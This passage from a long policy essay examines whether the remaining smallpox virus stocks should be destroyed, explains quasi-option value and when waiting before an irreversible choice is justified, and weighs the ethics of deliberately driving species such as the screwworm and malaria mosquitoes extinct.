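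Averages also don't show who would suffer. WHO estimated in 2019 that stockpiles around the world held 600–700 million doses of vaccine, but its own physical stockpile held only 2.8 million, and four countries had pledged another 27 million. According to Tucker, the United States had enough for its whole population by 2009. The People's Health Movement doubted in 2024 that countries would share vaccine fairly in an outbreak. Governments in Africa and Asia therefore have reason to fear an accident more than the two governments that would be responsible for it.

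### Making possession a crime

Hammond wanted countries to treat possession of the virus as a crime against humanity because this would make the rule clearer. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, permits research on pathogens for protective purposes, so a government caught with the virus could say it was working on a vaccine. If nobody could lawfully hold the virus, the government's purpose would not matter.

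Retentionists ask why the two repositories would have to destroy their stocks before a treaty could make possession of the virus a crime. The treaty could simply exempt Atlanta and Novosibirsk. But that would be politically difficult, because the United States and Russia would be asking other countries to accept a prohibition from which they had exempted themselves. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, a medical article that favours destruction, warns that hostile governments could cite the American and Russian stocks to justify weapons of their own.

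If Alibekov's account is accurate, the Soviet Union made tons of smallpox virus as a weapon while it was a party to the convention. Such a rule would probably not deter a government prepared to do that. It would do more to restrain laboratories that want to stay within the law, and it would give other countries firmer grounds for sanctions. Both benefits depend on governments passing and enforcing laws, and destroying the samples would not make them do so.

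### Whose virus is it?

Many of the samples in the two repositories came from other countries. Destructionists argue that the United States and Russia hold the samples in trust for all countries and have no right to treat them as national property.

In 2007 WHO surveyed countries that had transferred their virus collections, and its secretariat concluded that ownership was uncertain and varied from one transfer to another. Seven countries replied. One, which WHO did not name, said that it still owned its samples. The other six had given up their rights or had sent the samples with documents that did not mention ownership.

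If the stocks are held in trust, there is a strong case that the custodians should not decide their fate alone, but this is a weak argument for destruction. The country that claims ownership could object to the destruction of its samples as easily as to their retention. Other countries could ask for their own scientists to work with the virus, arguing that research vital to American security must be vital to theirs too. Tucker points out that WHO would have to consider such a request, although every additional scientist with access would increase the risk of an accident or theft.

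### Nobody can prove that the virus is gone

If the Assembly set a date for destruction and both governments agreed to it, WHO staff could watch technicians destroy every declared sample, but they could not establish that nobody had removed one beforehand. An old inventory is not a complete guide to what should be there, because laboratory work with live virus produces more of it.

In 2008 Vector told WHO's advisory committee that it had thrown out 200 samples as non-viable duplicates, reducing its collection from 891 to 691. No one from WHO had verified this. The samples may well have been worthless, but other governments have only Vector's word that they no longer exist.

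A serious check would need inspectors who could go anywhere at short notice and whom no government could refuse. Tucker thought it unlikely that the United States, Russia or any other suspected country would accept this.

If governments chose destruction, they would therefore know exactly what they were giving up, namely the declared samples in Atlanta and Novosibirsk. That loss would be irreversible, but they could not know whether it had rid the world of variola virus.

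Retentionists conclude that destruction would be largely meaningless and might create false confidence. The first point is weaker, because a destroyed sample cannot escape or be stolen. Other samples may exist, but destroying the known stocks would still reduce the danger, even if nobody could show that it had ended.

### Sixteen forgotten vials

The discovery in Maryland in June 2014 confirmed the previously theoretical worry that overlooked vials could still hold viable smallpox virus. WHO's account describes 16 decades-old vials that were labelled as variola or suspected of containing it, six of which held viable virus.

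The vials found in 2014 support the retentionist claim that unknown samples exist, but not the more alarming claim about secret weapons. They were leftovers that a facility in the United States, one of the two countries entrusted with the virus, had lost track of. They also count against the argument in *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* that any new case of smallpox must be deliberate once the official stocks are gone. Investigators would also have to consider a forgotten vial as the source.

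The CDC could presumably have sought to keep the one strain that was new to science, but it recorded the full genetic sequence, apparently considered that enough, and destroyed the strain with the rest. This small irreversible elimination fits poorly with the argument from unforeseen uses. If any strain might one day prove valuable, a previously unknown one had a stronger case for being kept than most of the 229 already in the CDC's freezer.

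### If the virus could return anyway

In 2015, WHO's expert group concluded that advances in biology had raised the risk of smallpox returning. This means that destroying the virus would do less harm, because the loss to science might not be permanent, but also less good, because the world could not count on being free of smallpox afterwards. Each side has used the conclusion to support its case. Retentionists say that a greater risk calls for better countermeasures, and thus for more research. Destructionists answer that the existing countermeasures are good enough, and that a universal ban on possession matters even more if new sources of the virus are possible.

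The finding alone is not enough to justify either keeping or destroying the virus. The case for keeping it still depends on better countermeasures requiring live variola, while the case for destroying it depends on a ban deterring the people most likely to break it.

The finding also affects people unequally. WHO prohibits attempts to recreate the virus, so its destruction would remain irreversible for scientists who obey the rules, unless WHO changed them, but not necessarily for someone willing to break them. Other countries have least reason to fear the scientists who obey. The case fits Pols and Romijn's idea that a change is irreversible *for a party*.

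The People's Health Movement argues that this newer risk would not have arisen if countries had destroyed the stocks in 1996, because scientists had not yet sequenced the virus. That history is doubtful, because scientists had begun sequencing the virus in the early 1990s to prepare for its destruction. The sequences were supposed to make it acceptable to destroy the samples, but destruction is now less final because the virus could be recreated from them.

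According to the network's summary, the 2015 group also considered remaining uses for the virus, such as a reference sample that could help doctors quickly identify an outbreak in a remote place. In its 2016 comment, the People's Health Movement called this the only remaining argument against destruction and asked for a more rigorous test of it. It objected in particular to allowing more laboratories to hold the virus, which would raise one risk to lower another. It also argued for destruction on grounds of precedent, warning that countries that refuse to destroy variola are unlikely to destroy any other dangerous pathogen they eradicate.

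### Tucker's bargain

Tucker thought that each camp was right about something. Destroying the official stocks would not remove the danger from hidden or new sources, and continuing to work with them created risks and resentment. In 2009 he proposed a compromise with five parts:

- The United States and Russia would each keep a few strains, perhaps ten, and would stop all research with live virus once regulators had licensed two effective drugs.
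- All countries would acknowledge the risk of new sources of the virus and pass laws with severe penalties for breaking WHO's rules.
- The two custodians would give up patent claims on the resulting drugs and vaccines in countries that wanted to make them, and would help to pay for a WHO stockpile.
- The United States would supply its smallpox drugs cheaply or free to African countries with mpox.
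- WHO would go on inspecting what remained.

Destruction would start with the samples of least scientific value. These included 14 laboratory hybrids that WHO's advisers had repeatedly recommended destroying, and about 200 strains at the CDC with no record of how they had affected patients.

One practical advantage of the plan over complete destruction is that other countries would not need proof that every sample was gone, because some virus would lawfully remain. The plan would also end the handling of live virus while preserving much of the value of unforeseen uses. Tucker expected critics to say that keeping a little of the virus was like being "a little bit pregnant". That objection is decisive for anyone who wants a universal ban on possession, since keeping even twenty samples would break the ban. A smaller collection would also do little to prevent insider theft, because a thief needs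 only one sample.

By January 2011 Tucker had moved further towards supporting destruction. CIDRAP News' *Expert says US should agree to destroy smallpox virus stocks* (2011) reports that he advised the United States to accept destruction, or at least to be ready to destroy all but a remnant. The FDA has since approved two drugs that work in different ways, so the condition he set in 2009 for ending live-virus research has arguably been met in the United States. The research continues, which suggests that licensing drugs was not the only obstacle to ending it.

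### Facts, values and trust

The arguments call for different kinds of answer, and better evidence would resolve only some of them.

| Kind of dispute | Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Does a given drug or test still need live variola? | Experiments with substitutes, and a decision by regulators |
| Facts | How likely is an accident or theft at a repository? | Incident records and inspections, though only roughly |
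| Facts | Are there undeclared stocks? | A discovery could prove it; nothing could disprove it |
| Values | How much is possible future knowledge worth against a small chance of catastrophe? | Political judgement |
| Values | May two countries impose a risk on others who have less protection? | Consent, or compensation that the others accept |
| Trust | Would both governments really destroy everything? | Inspections that neither is likely to allow |
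| Trust | Would they accept a decision by other countries about the samples? | An agreement on ownership and authority |

Since 2002 the Assembly has tied the date for destruction to the results of research. Research can establish whether a drug test needs live virus, but not how a government should weigh a rare disaster against knowledge that may never come. It also gives the American and Russian governments no reason to trust each other. If distrust is the main obstacle, another decade of successful projects could bring them no closer to agreement.

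The US withdrawal from WHO has made trust harder to build. In a March 2026 letter, twenty US senators wrote that CDC staff had taken part in inspections of the Russian stocks, and asked whether that would continue and how the CDC would otherwise confirm that Russia was meeting its obligations (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, had warned a year earlier that the United States needed to belong to WHO to inspect the Russian laboratory. WHO's visit to Atlanta in spring 2026 gave the United States no information about what Russia keeps near Novosibirsk.

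## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible choice?

People who wanted to postpone destroying the smallpox virus usually argued that scientists might learn something useful first. Economists worked out how to judge such arguments in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in a separate paper, considered a planner who can develop a tract of wild land now or later, cannot restore it afterwards, and does not yet know what it would be worth intact. They found that a standard comparison of expected costs and benefits favors development too strongly, because it leaves out what the planner could learn by waiting.

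Quasi-option value is the value of that learning. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it:

quasi-option value = *V*(wait, then choose with new information) − *V*(wait, then choose without it).

The planner waits in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the information. If the planner would learn nothing by waiting, the quasi-option value is zero. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that the information has value only because the planner can still act on it.

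### A worked example

Imagine a government that can eliminate something for good. Elimination gains 10 units of benefit if the thing has no future use, which has a probability of 70 per cent, and loses 20 if it does have one. Acting now is therefore worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Keeping the thing for good is worth 0, so the standard comparison favours elimination.

If waiting one period revealed whether the thing was useless, the government could then eliminate it only if it was. That would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If the government waited and learned nothing, it would face the same choice at the same odds, worth 1. The quasi-option value is the difference, 7 − 1 = 6.

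In practice waiting has a cost, and it may teach nothing. If it costs *c* and reveals the truth with probability *p*, it is worth

7*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) − *c* = 1 + 6*p* − *c*.

Waiting is better than acting now only when 6*p* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of learning the truth and *c* is the loss from waiting. If *c* is 2, *p* must be greater than one third.

Waiting can also risk an accident. If keeping the thing for one period carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cause a loss of 200, the expected loss from waiting that period is again 2. The table shows how quickly a higher risk offsets the value of learning.

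| Chance of an accident costing 200 | Expected cost of one period's wait | Chance of learning needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | More than 17% |
| 1% | 2 | More than 33% |
| 2% | 4 | More than 67% |
| 3% | 6 | Even certainty only breaks even |

These figures include the risk for only one period. If the risk continued for as long as the thing existed, ten periods at 1 per cent would bring an expected accident loss of 20, equal to the value of the future use. Learning that the thing has a use would then justify keeping it for a while, but not indefinitely.

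### A positive value is not a reason to wait

Economists at first disagreed about how quasi-option value relates to the ordinary value of information. The ordinary value is what a decision-maker gains from being able to learn while free to act at any time. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the two are distinct. Quasi-option value is a *conditional* value of information, meaning what learning is worth if the decision-maker does not act yet. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) points out that it can therefore be positive even when acting at once is the better choice.

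One of Traeger's examples shows how a positive quasi-option value can be too small to justify waiting. An investment costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so investing now has an expected value of 1. An investor who waits one period learns which it will be and invests only if it pays 4. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5 next period, or 0.75 today if the investor values next period's benefits half as much as today's. The quasi-option value is 0.25, but the investor should still invest now.

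Even specialists can confuse the two. When the economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed that quasi-option value is always positive, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) argued in *Quasi-Option Value* that he had mistaken it for the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They also recalled Arrow and Fisher's warning that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". So if an AI adviser reported only a positive quasi-option value, a ministry could not tell whether to wait. It would also need to know the cost of waiting and the benefit of acting now.

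But even a modest quasi-option value can change a decision. In 1977 researchers found a perennial relative of corn in a remote part of Mexico that was slated for development, according to *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983). Farmers must replant ordinary corn every year, and a perennial hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion annually, though Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural.

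In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann built a partly hypothetical calculation around this plant. They assumed only a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing it and $0.763 billion from preserving it. Yet the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so the planner should have waited unless development offered at least that much more than preservation in the first period. A planner who ignored the chance of learning more would have developed the land for any immediate gain.

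The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, reports that few studies have measured quasi-option value in real decisions and that their results vary widely. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75 per cent of the average amount respondents would pay. The OECD also warns against adding quasi-option value to a project's other benefits, because an analysis that allows for a later, better-informed choice already includes it.

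### Some things can be learned only by acting

The argument for waiting assumes that information will arrive whether or not anyone acts. In their 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, which comes only from the act itself. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a stretch of seabed holds enough oil to sell. When learning is dependent, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for doing something now. Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning usually described conservation decisions better, since biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing its habitat.

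Research on variola fits the independent pattern, because scientists can test a drug without destroying the virus. Malaria mosquitoes are a mixed case, because ecologists can study what eats them before anyone suppresses them, but some effects on other species might appear only once mosquito numbers fell. That would favour a small, local suppression over both full extinction and further study, provided it could be undone.

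The theory is also less certain when smaller steps are available. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved that the prospect of learning favours delay when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the scale of the action. Economists have disputed whether this holds in other cases. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it widely does, and that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. The theory therefore gives more certain guidance on making a species extinct, which is all or nothing, than on Tucker's proposal to reduce the virus collections to a few strains, which is a partial step.

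### When waiting can also do irreversible harm

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's planner could lose something for good only by acting. Economists studying climate policy faced a harder problem, because waiting could also cause a permanent loss. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility. A government that makes power stations install expensive equipment cannot recover the money if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait. But pollution in the meantime may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck calls the first a sunk cost and the second a "sunk benefit", meaning a benefit of acting now that a later policy could not recover.

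Either of these effects can outweigh the other. Pindyck reports a result by the economist Charles Kolstad, who modelled a pollutant that never disappears. If cutting emissions involved no sunk cost, then the faster people expected to learn, the less they should pollute at first. If some of the cost was sunk, uncertainty could raise or lower initial emissions. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) later developed the theory of this tension, in which a society may regret either the damage it allowed or the equipment it bought.

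Some models support waiting. Economists had argued that the chance of learning more about climate damage was a reason to make deeper emissions cuts immediately. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the standard conditions for that conclusion. In their adaptation of an existing climate model, the prospect of better information favoured smaller initial cuts for most of the values they tried. The economist Charles Sims likewise notes that economic irreversibility often has a larger effect than environmental irreversibility, though some climate models show the reverse. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, conclude that when both are present, two thresholds should guide policy, one environmental and one economic.

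In the smallpox case, destroying the stocks corresponds to the protective policy. Its sunk cost is the lost virus, and its sunk benefit is any outbreak it prevents. A gene drive that ended malaria transmission would have the same structure, with the species as the sunk cost and the lives saved as the sunk benefit. The accident in the worked example would do permanent harm, which the calculation already includes through *c*.

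For malaria mosquitoes, *c* would include only the deaths that a gene drive would have prevented and other measures did not, so *c* depends on how well a government uses those measures while it waits.

### Each delay needs a fresh reason

Waiting is usually reasonable the first time, when little research exists. By the second or fifth renewal, both *p* and *c* may have changed, but officials may still treat the original reason as in force. Each renewal should depend on the chance of learning something in the next period, regardless of how much has already been spent on research.

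If a period of research produces no answer, that is evidence that the chance of getting one is lower. Suppose officials think it equally likely that research has an 80 per cent chance of answering their question in any period or that it cannot answer it at all. The overall chance of an answer in the first period is then 40 per cent. This exceeds the one third required in the worked example, so waiting is justified at a cost of 2.

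If the period ends without an answer, the probability that the question is answerable falls from one half to one sixth. The chance of an answer in the next period drops to about 13 per cent, so the original reason for waiting no longer justifies a second delay with the same losses. New evidence, such as a better research method, could still justify one.

The case for waiting can also end when research answers the question that the delay was meant to settle. Further delay then has the same drawbacks but teaches us nothing more about that question. Supporters of delay may raise a new question, and they may be right to, but it has to justify the wait by itself.

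Pindyck's model suggests a further discipline. He treats timing as a question of when to stop waiting, in a world where some uncertainty about the future never goes away. Greater uncertainty raises the level of harm at which society should adopt a policy, but it does not remove that level. A body that postpones a decision can likewise state in advance what finding would lead it to act. At each renewal it should be able to answer four questions:

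- What does it still need to know?
- Which possible answer would change its decision?
- How likely is research to supply an answer before the next review, given the results so far?
- What will this delay cost, and who will bear that cost?

The second question is the easiest to overlook. If the thing in the worked example were of so little future use that eliminating it still gained 1 on balance, the government would eliminate it whatever a study found, so even a perfect study would have no value for this decision.

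### When the question is about values

Research may also fail to settle a dispute because the parties disagree about what matters, even if they agree on every probability. In the worked example, waiting can reveal whether the thing has a future use, but not whether losing that use should count as 20. Someone who put the loss at 2 would value acting now at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. Waiting for certain knowledge would still be worth 7, so the quasi-option value would be only 0.6. If delay itself subtracts 2, this person should never wait, while someone who put the loss at 20 should wait if *p* exceeds one third.

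Extinction is especially likely to produce disputes of this sort. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) links one idea of irreversibility, lost flexibility, to climate change and the other, the loss of something unique, to extinction. On the second view, no amount of money or other goods fully makes up for a lost species, though the species' value is not infinite. A health ministry could learn from another decade of mosquito research what else the animals that eat mosquitoes feed on, but the research could not settle how much a species' existence matters compared with children's lives.

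Delay can still help with such questions if people use it to argue, negotiate or seek the consent of those affected. A government that wants time for this should organise talks, set a date for them to end and judge the delay by whether the parties have changed their positions rather than by laboratory results.

### What the smallpox record can show

No agreed figures exist for *p* or *c*, so nobody can use this theory to calculate whether any of the World Health Assembly's repeated postponements was worthwhile.

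There was some chance of learning more by waiting. The research contributed to licensed drugs and settled some questions. Infection Control Today reported that Hammond argued in 2007 that WHO's experts had already agreed there was no longer a valid reason to keep the virus for DNA sequencing. But answers to individual questions did not lead to a decision, and since 2002 the Assembly's members have not had to estimate what they would learn by waiting another few years, or how risky waiting would be.

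The record is even less useful for estimating the risk of an escape while waiting. The fatal Birmingham accident that Tucker describes happened before WHO had gathered the known stocks into two repositories, so it cannot be used to estimate the yearly risk at the laboratories that hold them now. A long period without an accident would not establish that the risk is low, either. If the yearly chance of an escape were 1 per cent, as in the worked example, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of going 40 years without one.

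The outcome alone also cannot show whether a decision was sound. If the virus never escapes, the governments that kept it may have judged the risk correctly or been lucky. Even if it escaped tomorrow, the 1999 decision to wait three years for specific medicines could still have been reasonable given what delegates knew then. The later extensions are harder to defend on that basis, although delegates may have had good reasons for them.

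### Can anyone use the rule when the odds are unknown?

A critic could object that a rule with two unknown quantities has little practical use. The OECD accepts that decision-makers sometimes face "pure uncertainty", in which they cannot assign probabilities, but replies that waiting may reveal those probabilities. This only partly answers the objection, because someone must still judge how likely waiting is to reveal them.

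A better defence is that the rule does not always need exact figures. In the worked example, when the loss from waiting is 2, a government should wait if it puts the chance of learning anywhere between 50 and 90 per cent, but not if it puts the chance below 20 per cent. Disagreement affects the decision only if the estimates fall on both sides of one third, the threshold above which waiting is worthwhile.

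The probability that the thing has a future use is more of a problem, because a small change in it can reverse the decision. At 30 per cent, acting now is worth 1; at 35 per cent, it is worth −0.5, and the government should prefer to keep the thing. But the value of learning whether it has a future use barely changes, rising from 6 to 6.5. At 10 per cent, acting now would be worth 7 and learning only 2. Information is worth most when the choice is close, so not knowing which option is better can be a good reason to wait, as long as someone has a realistic way of finding out.

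### Bias towards leaving things as they are

Another worry is that talk of preserving options makes inaction seem to have no downside. Under Sunstein's precautionary rule, society makes sacrifices to freeze the status quo while it learns, and these can be too large. Freezing the status quo may also be the wrong approach, since keeping options open sometimes requires acting first. In the 2008 paper he contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and suggests that cutting greenhouse gas emissions early may leave later generations more choices than waiting for better science.

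Opportunities to act can also disappear. *adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends asking whether a similar action will still be available later, with similar benefits. For smallpox, the US withdrawal from WHO and the expert group's 2015 finding make that less likely. Waiting preserved the virus but may have weakened the option of destroying it by agreement.

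Sunstein describes the standard call option as a right to buy an asset at a stated price before a stated date. Similar terms would help with the decision to keep variola, the smallpox virus. The current permission to keep it has no expiry date, and there is no agreement on how much added risk to accept.

### Decision-makers who gain from delay

The rule assumes that whoever decides to wait counts all the harm that waiting could cause. But the custodian of a dangerous collection may get most of the benefits of the research while people elsewhere bear most of the risk. If the custodian counted only a tenth of the harm from an accident, it would put the harm from waiting at 0.2 instead of 2. It would then accept a delay with little more than a 3 per cent chance of learning anything, when counting all the harm would require a chance of over 33 per cent. It could make this mistake without bad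 intentions or errors in its arithmetic.

Hammond's account of the smallpox programme raises this concern. He said the United States and Russia balked at destroying the virus in 1999 and then accelerated their research on it. This does not prove that either government acted from self-interest, because governments that sincerely believed more research was necessary would also have expanded it. But it means that their estimates of *p* and *c* should not be the only ones.

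Acting quickly can be just as self-serving as waiting. A company that sells an elimination technology, or a minister who wants a result before an election, has reason to understate what people might learn by waiting. People who would benefit from either waiting or acting should not make the final estimates. Independent reviewers could make their own, and the people exposed to the risk could say whether the assumed losses match what they stand to lose.

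## When, if ever, is it right to end a species on purpose?

Even after a government has learned all it can by waiting, it has to decide how much weight to give a harmful species' existence against the harm it does. Nineteen ethicists, biologists and social scientists met at Arizona State University in May 2024 to discuss that question. A year later, they jointly concluded in *Science* that deliberate full extinction might occasionally be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely" (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*).

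They examined three cases in which genetic methods, some still in development, might end a species. They define full extinction as the loss of a species everywhere outside holding facilities, so a captive colony could survive, as the smallpox virus does in its two repositories.

| Species | What people might end | Main harm | The authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New World screwworm | The whole species | Larvae eat livestock, wild animals and sometimes people alive | Most accept full extinction |
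| *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes | Local populations, with a very slight risk to the species | Malaria | They do not endorse full extinction |
| House mouse, black rat, Norway rat | Island populations, with a very slight risk to the species | Threat to endangered island birds | Local extinction only, and only if the global risk is negligible |

The authors did not apply a formula and deny that simple, universal criteria exist. They do not say how many of them dissented on the screwworm. One of them, the entomologist Maxwell Scott, has a professional stake in that case, since the paper cites his research on genetic control of the fly.

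### The screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds and body openings of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat the living flesh, and the infections that follow can kill. According to an essay for The Hastings Center, an infestation can reportedly kill a healthy steer in weeks.

Governments have already eliminated the screwworm fly from much of its range. The United States considered itself rid of the fly in 1966, after releasing large numbers of sterile males, and then worked with its neighbours to push it south through Mexico and Central America, as Gibbs recounts in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (2026). The fly survives across most of South America, where the same method would probably cost too much. Kaebnick and colleagues expect genetic methods to lower the cost, so full extinction has become a practical possibility.

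The fly has since returned to much of that territory. Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak in 2023, and the fly then spread through every country in Central America and into Mexico. By October 2026, those countries had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. The United States confirmed its first case on June 3, 2026. By mid-November it had 139 cases across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, none of them in people and 53 of them from that month, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026).

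The American response aims at local extinction. Officials are restricting the movement of animals and releasing sterile flies raised by scientists in the United States, Mexico and Panama. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* asks whether there will be enough. In 2025 Kaebnick and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet sought approval for the genetically improved methods. *Screwworm Cases Rise in US as Officials Deploy Sterile Flies and AI* (Eastman, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture was promoting an engineered fly as a more efficient way to produce sterile males.

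The *Science* paper treats the resurgence as a sign that only full extinction would be a permanent solution. Its other reasons for extinction are the suffering of infested animals, the threat to food supplies and the slow, painful deaths of some human victims. Its reasons against are any value the species has in itself and its possible ecological benefits, such as limiting deer numbers or feeding predators. It argues that these reasons are weak. People who live with the fly consider it one of the worst pests, and its removal from North and Central America caused no known substantial environmental damage. But few researchers have studied its ecological role, so the absence of known damage is only modest reassurance.

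The complex-systems researcher Ricard Solé offered some reassurance from the case of the passenger pigeon, once the most abundant bird in the United States. Responding to the paper in *An article analyses the ethical challenges of extinguishing species through genetic modification* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), he said that other species filled the gap after hunters wiped the pigeon out. But his example concerns only how ecosystems function, and the conservationist Aldo Leopold wrote in 1949 that people still mourned the pigeon.

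### The mosquitoes

Malaria kills far more people than the screwworm does, and Kaebnick and colleagues call the argument for ending *Anopheles gambiae* "arguably even stronger". They also doubt that ecosystems would suffer much, because another mosquito would probably fill the role of any one species in the group.

An earlier expert workshop supports them on the ecology. *Results from the Workshop "Problem Formulation for the Use of Gene Drive in Mosquitoes"* (Roberts, Paes de Andrade and colleagues, 2017) reports a consensus that no animal is known to depend on *Anopheles gambiae* as its sole or main food, except possibly a few spiders that prefer mosquitoes of this kind. The participants thought that losing the species from a particular environment was unlikely to harm biodiversity. They drew on experience with local mosquito control, and nobody has comparable experience of losing the species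 everywhere.

Kaebnick and colleagues nevertheless decline to endorse driving the mosquitoes extinct, because ending malaria requires eliminating only *Plasmodium*, the single-celled parasite that causes it. Bed nets, better health care, vaccines and perhaps a gene drive that stops mosquitoes from carrying the parasite could together achieve this without wiping out the mosquitoes. They accept that temporarily suppressing local mosquito populations in Africa might prove necessary.

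Readers can easily miss this distinction. Marc Güell, a synthetic biologist who also replied through Science Media Centre Spain, said the paper found extinction justifiable for both the screwworm and the mosquito. He added that the "harm by omission" is very great with malaria. That is a fair challenge to the paper's actual verdict.

### Rats and mice

Invasive rats and mice threaten endangered birds on islands across Oceania. A gene drive could remove them more humanely than traps and poison, with less damage to other wildlife. But a few modified animals might leave the island and spread the gene drive through the species' whole range. According to one paper, neither its authors nor any other commentators would accept a non-negligible risk of global extinction to achieve a local one.

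They do not say how small a risk must be to count as negligible, and simply counting the species likely to be lost would not support such a strict rule. Suppose a release would certainly save one bird species and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the house mouse worldwide. Someone who valued all species equally and wanted to lose as few as possible would go ahead. Someone who refused would need a further reason, perhaps that causing an extinction is worse than failing to prevent one, or that nobody can estimate such a risk reliably enough.

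Some opponents object to the whole approach. A conservationist's essay, published by GMWatch as *The perils of planned extinctions*, calls it "appalling" to answer human-caused extinctions with more of them. But if rats are eating the last birds of a species on an island, leaving the rats alone may also lead to a human-caused extinction, since people usually brought the rats there.

### Why ending a species might be wrong

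This caution about deliberate extinction makes sense only if the end of a species is a loss in its own right. Philosophers disagree about what that loss consists of, and Wienhues and colleagues review the main answers.

One view is that species are valuable in themselves. Holmes Rolston regards a species as a form of life that has maintained itself through time and has value whether or not anyone recognises it. He calls a human-caused extinction a "superkilling". Lawrence Johnson thinks species have interests, and Ian Smith thinks they can flourish. If any of them is right, the screwworm's extinction would be a loss even if nobody missed it. Critics reply that a species is not a living being and that nothing can go well or badly for it.

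Ronald Sandler, one of the nineteen *Science* authors, defends a view that assumes less: a species can matter for its own sake because people value it, whether from preference or deeper commitment. This view gives tigers strong protection and screwworms almost none, though someone whose religion or philosophy honours every form of life would have grounds to object to eradicating screwworms.

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Sylvan proposed a thought experiment in which the last person on earth painlessly destroys every other living thing they can. No other human being loses anything, yet Sylvan thought the act plainly wrong on environmental grounds. Destroying only the screwworm, and so freeing its hosts from the parasite, would be much less obviously wrong. Even Rolston and Smith make exceptions for mosquitoes that transmit malaria, so someone can believe that species have intrinsic value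 without believing that all of them must be saved.

Other philosophers think that when ending a species is wrong, it is wrong because it harms individual animals. For the animal-rights theorist Tom Regan, protecting a natural community follows from respecting the rights of the animals in it. On such views, ending a fly species by sterility is troubling only if it wrongs particular flies, and it may wrong very few, because the population shrinks as eggs fail to hatch. The biologists Michael Soulé and Bruce Wilcox wrote, "Death is one thing; an end to birth is something else." A sterile-fly campaign works almost entirely by preventing births, so people who find it disturbing must care about something besides the welfare of individual flies.

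A species may be valuable for the variety it adds to life. The philosopher Arne Naess held that the richness and diversity of life are valuable in themselves, and Brendan Cline argues that each species embodies an irreplaceable design. Losing the screwworm, a single species of fly, would barely reduce the variety of insects. Cline's argument is harder to set aside, because the screwworm's way of life is as much a product of long evolution as an eagle's.

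Joel Feinberg denied that species could have rights. He thought people had a duty to protect endangered species, but that they owed it to future human beings. This is the weakest ground for protecting the screwworm, since later generations would probably be glad to inherit a world without it. They might regret losing the chance to study it, but a captive colony would preserve much of that chance.

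### Why it might be right

The case for ending a harmful species starts from the fact that individuals can suffer and die in a sense that a species cannot. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). About 95 per cent of the deaths were in WHO's African region, and most were of children under five. Anyone who would let some of these children die to keep one mosquito species in existence has to justify that choice. The intrinsic value of species, which philosophers still dispute, is a weak justification for a child's death.

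Wienhues and colleagues conclude that ending a species in such a case might even be morally required. Inaction is also a choice, and Kaebnick and colleagues accept that it needs its own justification.

The suffering of animals adds to the case for ending the screwworm. The Hastings essay gives the most weight to the pain of domestic animals and says that "mere economic interest would not suffice". According to the essay, people probably owe less to wild animals than to animals in their care. But an infested deer presumably suffers much as a steer does. If pain matters regardless of who owns the animal, ending the screwworm would do more good than the essay's main argument implies.

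This benefit is attractive partly because it is permanent, though permanence is normally the chief objection to extinction. A country that has achieved local extinction must guard its borders indefinitely, and one failure can bring the suffering back. Full extinction would spare every later generation of hosts without further effort.

### The necessity test

Both sets of reasons can be sound. When they conflict, Kaebnick and colleagues apply a necessity test by asking whether people can end the harm without ending the species. The test explains how they could accept the extinction of a fly that rarely kills people but refuse to endorse the extinction of mosquitoes that help kill hundreds of thousands.

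The Hastings essay contrasts the screwworm with malaria. It argues that only eliminating the screwworm can relieve the suffering it causes, because the insect itself does the harm. With malaria, people can attack the parasite and spare the mosquito that carries it.

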